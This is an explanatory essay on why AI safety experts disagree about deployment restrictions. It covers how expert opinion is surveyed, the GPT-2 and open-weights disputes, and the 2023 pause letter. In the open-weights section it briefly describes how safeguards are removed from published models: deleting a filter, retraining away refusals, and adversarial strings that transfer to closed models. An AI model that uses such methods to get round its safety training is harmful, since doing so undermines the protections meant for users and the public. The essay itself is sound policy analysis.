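# How and why AI safety experts disagree about deployment restrictions and other interventions

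## The interventions in dispute and how expert opinion is measured

A deployment restriction is any limit on who may use a finished artificial intelligence (AI) model, for what, or when its developer releases it. Developers have placed such limits on their own models since at least 2019. Since 2023, researchers and legislators have also argued over stronger measures, including bans and halts to the training of new models. Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Experts see much of the same evidence but disagree because they expect different things from the technology, weigh the same outcomes differently, work in places that reward different conclusions, or differ on whether a given rule would do what its supporters promise.

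### From testing to a ban

The mildest intervention is to hold back a finished model while staff or outsiders test it for dangerous abilities. The interview study *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which reported spending six months on safety research and risk assessment before releasing GPT-4. Developers can go a little further and limit use by keeping the model on their own servers and letting only chosen companies send requests to it. The reason *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives for this practice is that the developer can then update or switch off every copy if a fault appears.

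Staged release means opening access in steps. OpenAI published its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019, using findings from the smaller versions to guide its decisions about the larger ones, as it explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Staged release does not always go as planned. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the model later, but the model leaked to the public after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

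The leak consisted of the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without asking its developer, so a developer that wants lasting control keeps them private. In 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and three smaller companies covered by *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) all kept the weights of their flagship models private. A developer can also release only part of a model, such as the weights without the training data or the source code. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that the risks and benefits depend on which parts are released.

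Under licensing, no developer may build or sell a model above some level of capability without government permission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested such a scheme to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. A red line is a limit that, if crossed, should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Scientists who met in Beijing proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, a red line that Field and colleagues cite. A pause stops work for a set time. The open letter of March 2023, for example, asked for six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4. A ban has no fixed end. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, to last until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports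 it.

This order is only rough. A government that can veto a release after a failed test has more power than one that licenses every applicant, and a red line may restrict nobody until somebody reaches it. The interventions differ more sharply in the evidence available. Testing, limits on use, staged release and private weights concern an existing model, which people can examine. A pause or a ban mostly concerns models that nobody has built, so both supporters and opponents have to argue from forecasts. That is one reason so much research on the dispute consists of asking people for predictions.

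### Who counts as an expert

Five groups supply most of the opinions. AI safety researchers work on keeping capable systems under human control, and many of them worry about human extinction. AI ethics researchers study harms that already occur, such as biased decisions, and who is responsible for them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe an ongoing dispute between the two. Critics of safety research argue that attention to remote catastrophes draws money and talent away from helping people whom AI harms today, while critics of ethics research reply that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. The two groups also seldom work together. Across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, 83% of the co-authorship links between regular authors were within the same group.

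Machine-learning researchers build and study the models, but most don't specialise in risk. Governance specialists, such as lawyers, political scientists and policy advisers, study rules and whether anyone can enforce them. Forecasters are included for their record of accurate predictions and may know little about AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute uses "superforecaster" only for people who finished a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or who had outstanding results on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. One person can belong to several of these groups.

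"Expert" has no settled meaning in this research, and each team defines it to suit its own question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defined an expert as someone who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. The survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) accepted anyone with graduate coursework in machine learning or a year of professional experience. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) required either two years in a relevant job, which could be at a policy think tank, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. A lawyer with five years at such a think tank could therefore count as an expert for Saeri's team but not for Grace's. An engineer one year into a first machine-learning job would qualify only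 for the P(doom) survey.

It is also unclear what an expert on this subject should be expert in. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) complained that few people know both how developers build AI and the fields in which it might do damage. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it. The engineer Granger Morgan cautioned in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) that some topics may have no experts whose knowledge gives them a basis for prediction. The future of AI could well be such a topic, at least in part, and nobody can know in advance whether it is.

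### What each instrument can show

Expert elicitation means collecting specialists' judgements in a structured way. Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* describes it as seeking carefully reasoned judgements about an uncertain quantity, often as probabilities, and warns against treating it as an easy substitute for missing science. Doing this properly takes time. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018) requires a well-defined question, suitable experts, a review of the evidence, steps to counter overconfidence and a record of the experts' reasoning. An online questionnaire sent to thousands of people can meet only some of these requirements.

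A Likert survey asks respondents to rate a statement on a fixed scale, often with five points from strong disagreement to strong agreement. It is cheap to run, and researchers can repeat an item over the years to track changes in opinion. But the answers don't show how respondents interpreted the statement. Of two people who strongly agree that developers should test models before release, one may picture a week of in-house checks and the other a government inspection, and neither has had to say what they would give up for it. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) point to other known weaknesses, including that respondents may want to give a respectable answer and that earlier questions can influence answers to later ones. They also reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI and found that 38 did not mention testing the questions beforehand.

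Some questions ask experts for a probability. The best known in this field is P(doom), a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. Asking for a number reveals differences that words can hide, since one person's "unlikely" may mean 10% and another's 0.1%. Numerical forecasts can also be scored once the outcome is known, though that is little help with extinction. Forecasts of dates can be handled in a similar way. Grace and colleagues took three pairs of year and probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The average is a usable group forecast, but it doesn't show how much the respondents disagree.

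A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event under a stated assumption. Forecasters estimate the chance of catastrophe if a restriction takes effect and again if it does not, and the difference is the effect they expect the restriction to have. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends questions of this kind because a decision-maker who is told only that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether any action would change it. But only one of the two scenarios will happen, so nobody can score the forecast for the other. The assumption can also mislead. A forecaster asked to assume a worldwide pause may picture a world that has just suffered an AI disaster, and may give a high probability of catastrophe for that reason rather than because the pause does harm.

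In a Delphi study, anonymous experts answer in rounds, see each other's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 people, of whom 214 completed all three. Anonymity makes it easier to contradict a famous colleague, and the procedure can resolve disagreements caused by misread definitions, but it cannot make people want the same things. Better data could in principle settle the panel's disagreement about who is exposed to each risk, but not its disagreement about who ought to bear responsibility. Agreement in the last round should also be interpreted carefully, because people may have moved towards the majority without hearing a better argument, or dissenters may have dropped out.

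Interviews are the best of these methods for finding out why people hold a view, because the interviewer can ask what would change their mind, but they are a poor guide to how many people hold it. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 for 40 to 60 minutes each. One author then sorted the answers into themes, and nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way.

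An open letter shows only that certain people were willing to sign a text in public, although reporters and politicians often treat one as a poll. Nobody counts those who read it and declined, and a signature does not show which sentences the signatory meant to endorse. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) questioned early signatories of the 2023 pause letter for *Why They're Worried* and found that very few had signed because they thought a pause would follow.

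### Selection and framing

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. Even a small difference in willingness to respond can cause one. Suppose 30% of a profession is worried about AI, and 20% of the worried members answer a survey, compared with 10% of the rest. For every 1,000 members, 60 worried and 70 unworried ones reply, so the survey's estimate of the worried share is 46%.

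Response rates in this field are low enough that selection bias could distort the results. Grace's team heard from 15% of the researchers it contacted in 2023. It paid participants, gave few hints of the subject before they opted in, and found no large response bias when it checked. Saeri and colleagues let some experts nominate themselves and acknowledge that such people may be more concerned than their peers. In the other direction, Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, since optimists are more likely to join it.

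A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues measured one by giving random halves of their sample different versions of a question. Respondents who were asked how many years it would take for machines to have an even chance of beating human workers at every task answered 17 years. When the question fixed the years and asked for probabilities instead, the equivalent answer was 34 years. They also cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a million-fold depending on whether the question included example odds of other rare events. In the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some AI researchers said that the framing of the survey by Grace's team, together with its funders' links to the effective altruism movement, had tilted the results towards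 alarm. Randomly assigning the wordings only partly answers that complaint, because it shows how much the wording matters but not which wording is right.

### Same forecast, different verdict

Even a perfect measurement of how dangerous experts think AI is would not reveal which restrictions they favour. A simple illustration, with invented numbers, explains why. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe without the restriction, r the share of that risk which the restriction removes, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and c the cost of the delay. An expert who weighs only expected gains and losses backs the restriction if

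p × r × L > c.

Set L at 100, in whatever units also measure the cost.

| Expert | p | r | Benefit (p × r × L) | If c = 1 | If c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.2 | 2 | supports | supports |
| B | 10% | 0.05 | 0.5 | opposes | supports |
| C | 1% | 0.5 | 0.5 | opposes | supports |

A and B agree exactly about the danger but disagree about the restriction at a cost of 1, because B thinks it would barely work. C thinks catastrophe is ten times less likely than B does, yet B and C reach the same verdict at both costs. Rearranging the formula shows that each would accept a restriction only if r exceeds c ÷ (p × L). At a cost of 1, A and B need a restriction that removes more than a tenth of the risk. C would need one that removes more than all of it, so no argument about effectiveness could persuade C at that cost. Lowering the cost could, and C accepts the restriction at 0.2.

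The value of r can also be negative. If careful developers stop and less careful rivals take the lead, the restriction adds to the risk, so it does net harm even if the delay itself does none. With p at 10% and r at −0.1, the result is a loss of 1. This worry is common among people who take the danger seriously. One signatory of the pause letter told Struckman and Kupiec that companies were unlikely to stop, partly because they did not trust the others to do the same. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but were concerned about whether an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Their concern is about r and is compatible with a high p.

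Disagreements over L and c are often about values. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast but weigh security against innovation differently. For a harm that is already happening, p is 1, but an ethics researcher and a developer may still disagree about how much it matters and who should pay to prevent it. Some people would reject the calculation altogether because they think no company has the right to impose such a risk on others, whatever the expected benefit.

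The instruments measure different parts of the formula. P(doom) is an estimate of p. A Likert item on whether governments should impose a pause records respondents' verdicts but not their reasoning. A pair of conditional forecasts comes closest to measuring what matters for policy, because if the risk is p without the restriction and p × (1 − r) with it, the difference is p × r. Saeri and colleagues partly did this by asking for the likely severity of harm in two futures, one with no new safeguards and one with "pragmatic" ones. But they grouped the safeguards together without specifying them, and did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost. A particular restriction could therefore barely reduce a risk that the panel ranked near the top.

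## Open model weights, from GPT-2 to the open letters of July 2026

The dispute over publishing model weights is the oldest covered here and offers the most evidence about what restrictions achieve. It began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld most of it.

### What OpenAI withheld in 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. On familiar topics, the model could continue an opening with several plausible paragraphs about half the time. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would release a much smaller version but withhold the full model's weights, training code and dataset. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing emails. It admitted that it was unsure of the decision and that other researchers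 could rebuild the model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months. It adopted staged release in May, when it published a version about a quarter of the full size and shared larger ones with partners in AI and security research. One reason it gave was that many others could already train a system as good as the one it was publishing.

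Hugh Zhang had already argued for releasing GPT-2 in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), which distinguished destructive technologies from deceptive ones. An engineered virus harms people whatever they believe, so society has to restrict access to it. A deceptive technology loses most of its power once the public knows about it. In his account, Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew photographs could be altered, but Photoshop has done little damage because everyone now knows. Zhang considered GPT-2 deceptive and concluded that publicity would protect people better than secrecy, though he accepted a short delay if OpenAI committed to a release date. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019) countered that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media.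 Zhang's argument also fits forged photographs better than phishing, where the sender needs to fool only a few recipients in a million.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model but criticised how it had done so. OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model before the announcement, and headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed, while academics had no access and could not check how dangerous it was. The EFF also objected to OpenAI's use of "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for keeping a flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. The EFF thought the term did not fit because no manufacturer could fix the public's readiness to believe fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for ending the secrecy.

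OpenAI published the full model in November 2019, with an announcement that described its partners' findings. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest version, so the full model seemed to add little. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further on chosen examples) to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought it too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

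That record doesn't show who was right. Misuse may have been rare because the model was harmless, or because the delay gave people time to prepare. The critics' worry about research norms had some basis, since OpenAI's six-month follow-up listed two other groups that had chosen not to release their own large models. But withholding a model works only if rivals can't catch up cheaply. Five years later, Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, wrote that nobody can control a technology whose cost falls more than a hundredfold in half a decade (quoted in *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation*, 2024).

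### The case for keeping weights private

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made the fullest early case for restriction in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that openness had done more good than harm up to 2023, but argued that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first.

Publishing a model's weights is permanent. If a company finds a dangerous flaw in a published model, it can offer a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it, and a person who wants to exploit the flaw has reason to keep the old one. Safeguards are also easy to remove. Seger and colleagues report that a user could disable the safety filter on the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. If a developer has trained a model to refuse harmful requests, a user with the weights can train it to comply. Publishing one model can also weaken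 the safeguards of others. Researchers used the weights of open models to find strings of characters that made those models obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

Publishing a powerful model's weights also removes most of the cost of obtaining it. Seger and colleagues estimated that training the largest Llama 2 model, which Meta published in 2023, cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million. Renting the hardware to run it cost about $4 an hour. A group that could never have built such a model could therefore use one, and for some attacks it might need only a few good answers.

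Supporters of open weights often reply that open-source software is secure because so many people look for its faults. Seger and colleagues doubt the comparison holds. Attackers would probably find a software flaw anyway, and a patch usually fixes it completely and reaches users through automatic updates. With an AI model, developers often can't find the cause of bad behaviour, their fixes tend to be partial, and they can't update copies on other people's machines. Seger and colleagues call this conclusion tentative because the balance between attack and defence varies with the model and its use.

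*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI to nuclear material and proposes that states cooperate to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The comparison works better for chips, which few companies can make, than for weights. Weights are easy to copy, so a scheme to contain them has to prevent the first leak.

### Marginal risk and the benefits of openness

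Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what people could do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made it central to the case against broad restrictions. For example, if a language model gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen but the same facts are on the internet, publishing the model may add little to the danger.

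They set out six steps for assessing a misuse. An analyst should describe the threat and who would carry it out, establish how much of the harm already occurs without open models, list the existing defences, give evidence of what open models add, estimate how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. They checked seven studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They said this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient to demonstrate an added risk. By the same reasoning, an incomplete study cannot show that a model is safe.

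Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two cases and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for software that automatically finds security flaws, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Users had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular individuals, and some of the models ran on a phone. But those models had circulated so widely that restricting them was no longer feasible, so the researchers favoured action against versions built for abuse and against the spread of the images on platforms.

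The cybersecurity result describes the models of February 2024 and is now out of date as a guide to the strongest open ones. It depends on the assumption that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attackers and defenders. The baseline also matters. A model may add little to what a search engine offers and still be much more dangerous with its weights published than on a company's servers. A developer deciding whether to publish needs the comparison between published and withheld weights, because it estimates how much risk withholding them would remove. Even a perfect estimate would not settle the decision because, according to the paper, its method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot deal with dangers that nobody has thought of.

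The first benefit they describe is to research. Outsiders need a model's weights to study how it works internally, and they need the same model to remain available so that others can repeat their experiments. Companies regularly retire their hosted models. Some research, such as simulating how people behave online, is impossible with a model that refuses to produce offensive text. But weights alone are often not enough. Tracing a model's bias to its source also requires the training data, which developers of open models commonly withhold.

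The other main benefit of open weights is that they spread control over AI. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it may do for everyone who uses it, while people with the weights can set different rules. If thousands of products depend on one model, they also share its faults. Seger and colleagues argue that developers can get many of the benefits of open weights in less risky ways, including democratic oversight of AI companies and special access for researchers and auditors. Special access answers much of the research argument for open weights but less of the argument about power, because researchers still need the company's permission.

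### "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the marginal-risk paper, developed the case against restriction into a general view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly.

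Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, because the model can lack the information needed to recognise it. A request for a persuasive email to a company's employee looks the same whether the sender plans to advertise a product or steal a password, and the information that would distinguish the two is in the sender's other software. Refusing every such request would make the model useless to honest customers, but complying would help criminals. Against phishing, they would therefore rely mainly on email filters, browsers that block fraudulent sites, and staff training. For biological weapons, they would put the defences where an attacker has to buy materials.

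They call this approach resilience, meaning the capacity to limit harm when something goes wrong. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by banning open weights. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and training costs are small for a government. A society that relies on containment also has little protection if a model leaks. They also object on principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of contested beliefs that others can reasonably reject. They don't accept the usual calculation of expected gains and losses, because they think nobody has sound grounds for putting a probability on AI catastrophe.

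They admit that promoting open models could make a superintelligent system harder to control, whereas most of their proposals, such as early-warning systems and whistleblower protections, would help under any view of AI. They are cautious in recommending open models and want governments to be ready to change course.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, which forecasts very rapid progress in AI, disputes the assumption of slow change. It argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not cautious hospitals, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It disagrees more strongly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The project expects this within 2 to 10 years, and AI companies could begin it without waiting for wider adoption. If the project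 is right, cautious promotion of open models could be a serious mistake, because nobody could recall the released weights when the evidence changed.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case about misuse does not depend on slow adoption, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using a new tool. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee, and that this justifies government limits on what companies may release. They reply that open models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones, so restriction gains only months unless governments go much further, for instance by licensing every release. They also point out that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided experts for years. These tools were free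 to everyone, and defenders benefited from them because they had better access to their own systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still has two weaknesses, in cybersecurity and biology. They concede that AI may temporarily upset the balance in cybersecurity and that hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended. They also describe the US government as bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. A delay of a few months may therefore be more useful than they allow, if defenders use it, and they accept that testing before release could provide one. In biology, society cannot fix a vulnerable population the way it fixes a program. They answer that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, all of which governments can monitor.

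Some critics who reject the premise that AI is normal technology may still accept the policy on open weights, so agreement about the policy doesn't require agreement about how powerful AI will become. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) says that gradual effects do not make AI normal, but suggests that AI's abnormality makes it more important not to slow defenders down.

### The letter of July 2026 and Anthropic's reply

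In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the leading US systems. Reports followed that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July a group of companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising it. Nvidia's copy of the original letter has 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, which hosts open models. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although they sell mostly closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according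 to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

The signatories concede that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as strong as the attackers' and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and want targeted laws against unlawful copying.

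Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and another author of the 2019 GPT-2 announcement, replied on 27 July in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would protect his business from competition without stopping criminals or foreign armies. He asked for three other measures, which the table compares with the letter's position.

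| Question | Signatories of the letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Ban open weights? | No | No |
| Testing | Rigorous evaluation, with protections tied to demonstrated harms | Mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed |
| Distillation | Protect it as a normal technique; use targeted laws against unlawful copying | Stop industrial-scale operations, also by targeted means |
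| Computing power | More access for startups and researchers | No powerful chips or chipmaking equipment for China, and action against smuggling |
| Who gains from wide access? | Defenders and safety researchers | Possibly attackers, above all in biology |

The two sides agree on more than the publicity suggested. Amodei accepted that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some markets and give customers more control. He disagrees mainly about whether openness makes models safer. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to deploy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the difficulty of obtaining materials and skills to hold such an attacker back. Evidence about how difficult this is would bear directly on whether to release models openly or restrict them.

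The policies could conflict over testing. The signatories want protections to follow demonstrated harms, whereas Amodei wants tests before any harm occurs. He does not say what should happen to a model that fails. If failure blocked publication, the rule would effectively ban particular open models. Open models would also face a harder test, since testers would have to assume that users will remove the safeguards.

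Critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The White House had accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's model Fable, and The Next Web observed that this gave Anthropic a direct commercial grievance. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, objected that Anthropic sells to the US government and so opposes powerful AI only when the wrong state has it, which may be good US policy but is not a safety argument. The signatories have interests too, as free models create demand for the chips and cloud services that several of them sell. These interests don't show that either side is mistaken, but they do mean that the letter records company positions and is little evidence of what researchers inside those companies think. Amodei signed a separate statement by AI company employees, published the next day, on slowing automated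 AI development.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer may be able to publish a model's weights while leaving out some of what the model could have learned. In his reply for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that there may be promising ways to make open models safer, and cited research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training. A developer could also remove material about a dangerous subject, such as cyberattacks, from the training data.

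The method has an advantage over training a model to refuse. A model that refuses still has the ability, and a user with the weights can uncover it. If the model never learned the ability, an attacker has to teach it, which Seger and colleagues considered harder because it takes suitable data, computing power and expertise. The amount of protection would depend on how hard the ability is to restore. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose removing abilities that have both good and bad uses, arguing that defenders lose them too while determined attackers train their own tools. Partial removal would leave defenders with more of the ability but would also hinder attackers less.

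### What evidence could settle

Researchers could in principle measure how much a given model helps attackers and defenders, how quickly open models catch up with closed ones, and how easily a user can restore an ability the developer removed. Tests before release could show whether a novice gets further towards a weapon with the model than with a search engine, but not whether hospitals will fix their software in time. The answers may well differ by field, so the same model could be acceptable for its effects on cybersecurity but too dangerous for its effects on biology.

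Even if experts agreed on all of those measurements, they would still disagree about power. Kapoor and colleagues object to a few companies deciding alone what models may do, and in 2019 the EFF doubted that any single organisation could judge the ethics of its own work. The July signatories put more weight on American leadership and on customers' dependence on one supplier. Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful model. He considers open weights irrelevant to that risk, since such a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army. People who agree that concentrated power is dangerous can therefore support opposite rules, depending on whether they most distrust AI companies, their own government or a foreign one.

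## The 2023 call for a six-month pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from new technology, asked developers to pause the training of more powerful models, a more drastic step than keeping weights private. Its open letter drew objections from people who agree about little else. Some thought it ignored harms that AI was already causing, others thought the danger it warned about was remote, and a few thought a pause was far too little.

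### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023 and published the following week, called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. The letter urged governments to impose it if companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and independent experts would check compliance. The letter also called for governments to set up AI regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, make developers liable for harm and fund safety research.

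The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested a limit on the computation used in a training run. It also said that the pause would affect only the few companies able to train such models and would leave existing products alone.

The letter asked whether people should automate all jobs, create minds that might replace humans, risk losing control of civilisation, or let machines flood the media with propaganda. Propaganda was already a problem in 2023, while the replacement of humans was a forecast, and someone could sign out of concern about either.

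The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. Both signed it, as did Elon Musk. His foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute soon counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories. Struckman and Kupiec report more than 50,000 signatures within two months, though the institute's website now shows 31,810. Some early signatures were fake, including those of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who opposed the pause.

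No pause followed, and no government imposed a moratorium. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented when the letter appeared. The letter may have had smaller effects. The institute says that UNESCO used it to press governments to adopt its principles on AI ethics. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry who signed, believed companies had slowed a little but admitted nobody could know.

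### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories, together with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Roose (2023) pointed out in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that few people at the leading AI companies had signed the March letter.

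The statement was easier for them to sign because it contained no request for action. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a long list of interventions would have diluted the message. He wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about particular risks and remedies. In terms of the earlier formula, a signatory accepted that the chance of catastrophe (p) and the size of the loss (L) together deserved attention. The sentence does not cover how much any restriction would reduce the risk (r) or what it would cost (c). It also gives no value for p, so someone who put the risk of extinction at 1% could sign alongside someone who put it at 50%.

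Company leaders could therefore sign while, as Roose noted, they raced to build the technology they were warning about. They may have believed that a halt by one company would only help its rivals, or they may have found it convenient that the warning imposed no obligations.

### Why people signed the letter

Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted to know what people meant by signing the March letter. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions, some through questionnaires, and spoke to 21 signatories. The group included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads on five continents.

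Few of them agreed with the whole letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but expected the famous names to attract attention. One of them had not read the whole text.

Most signed to send a message to others. Reiner hoped the letter would give cautious companies an excuse to slow down. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Everyone who replied thought companies were developing AI too fast.

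Only a few shared the letter's focus on human extinction or the loss of control. Struckman and Kupiec report, without giving a number, that a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario. Vardi declined to predict whether doomsday was coming and wanted to deal with present dangers. Others worried about persuasive falsehoods, better phishing emails, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, and how quickly jobs might disappear.

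The signatories also wanted very different policies. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, wanted OpenAI to let others examine its data and training methods, but did not want it to stop its work. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in Johannesburg, wanted to limit public access to the largest models. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good results), favoured strong rules for industry that would not inhibit research. The software researcher James Koppel thought that nobody could safely build anything more powerful than GPT-4, and that even a 1% chance of extinction was reason enough not to try.

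The interviews with 37 signatories show that people signed the same letter for conflicting reasons, so a signature is weak evidence of what a person believed or wanted. The interviews can't show how common each view was among the tens of thousands who signed. The students wrote to early signatories, many of whom the institute had approached personally, and people with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves. The survey that Grace's team ran that autumn, with 2,778 respondents, is a better source for how many researchers feared extinction.

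### The objection from present harms

The first research the letter cited in support of its warning was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, rejected the letter within days. Their reply, published by the AI research institute DAIR (2023), is the best-known version of the distraction argument, the ethics researchers' complaint that attention to remote catastrophes crowds out attention to present harms.

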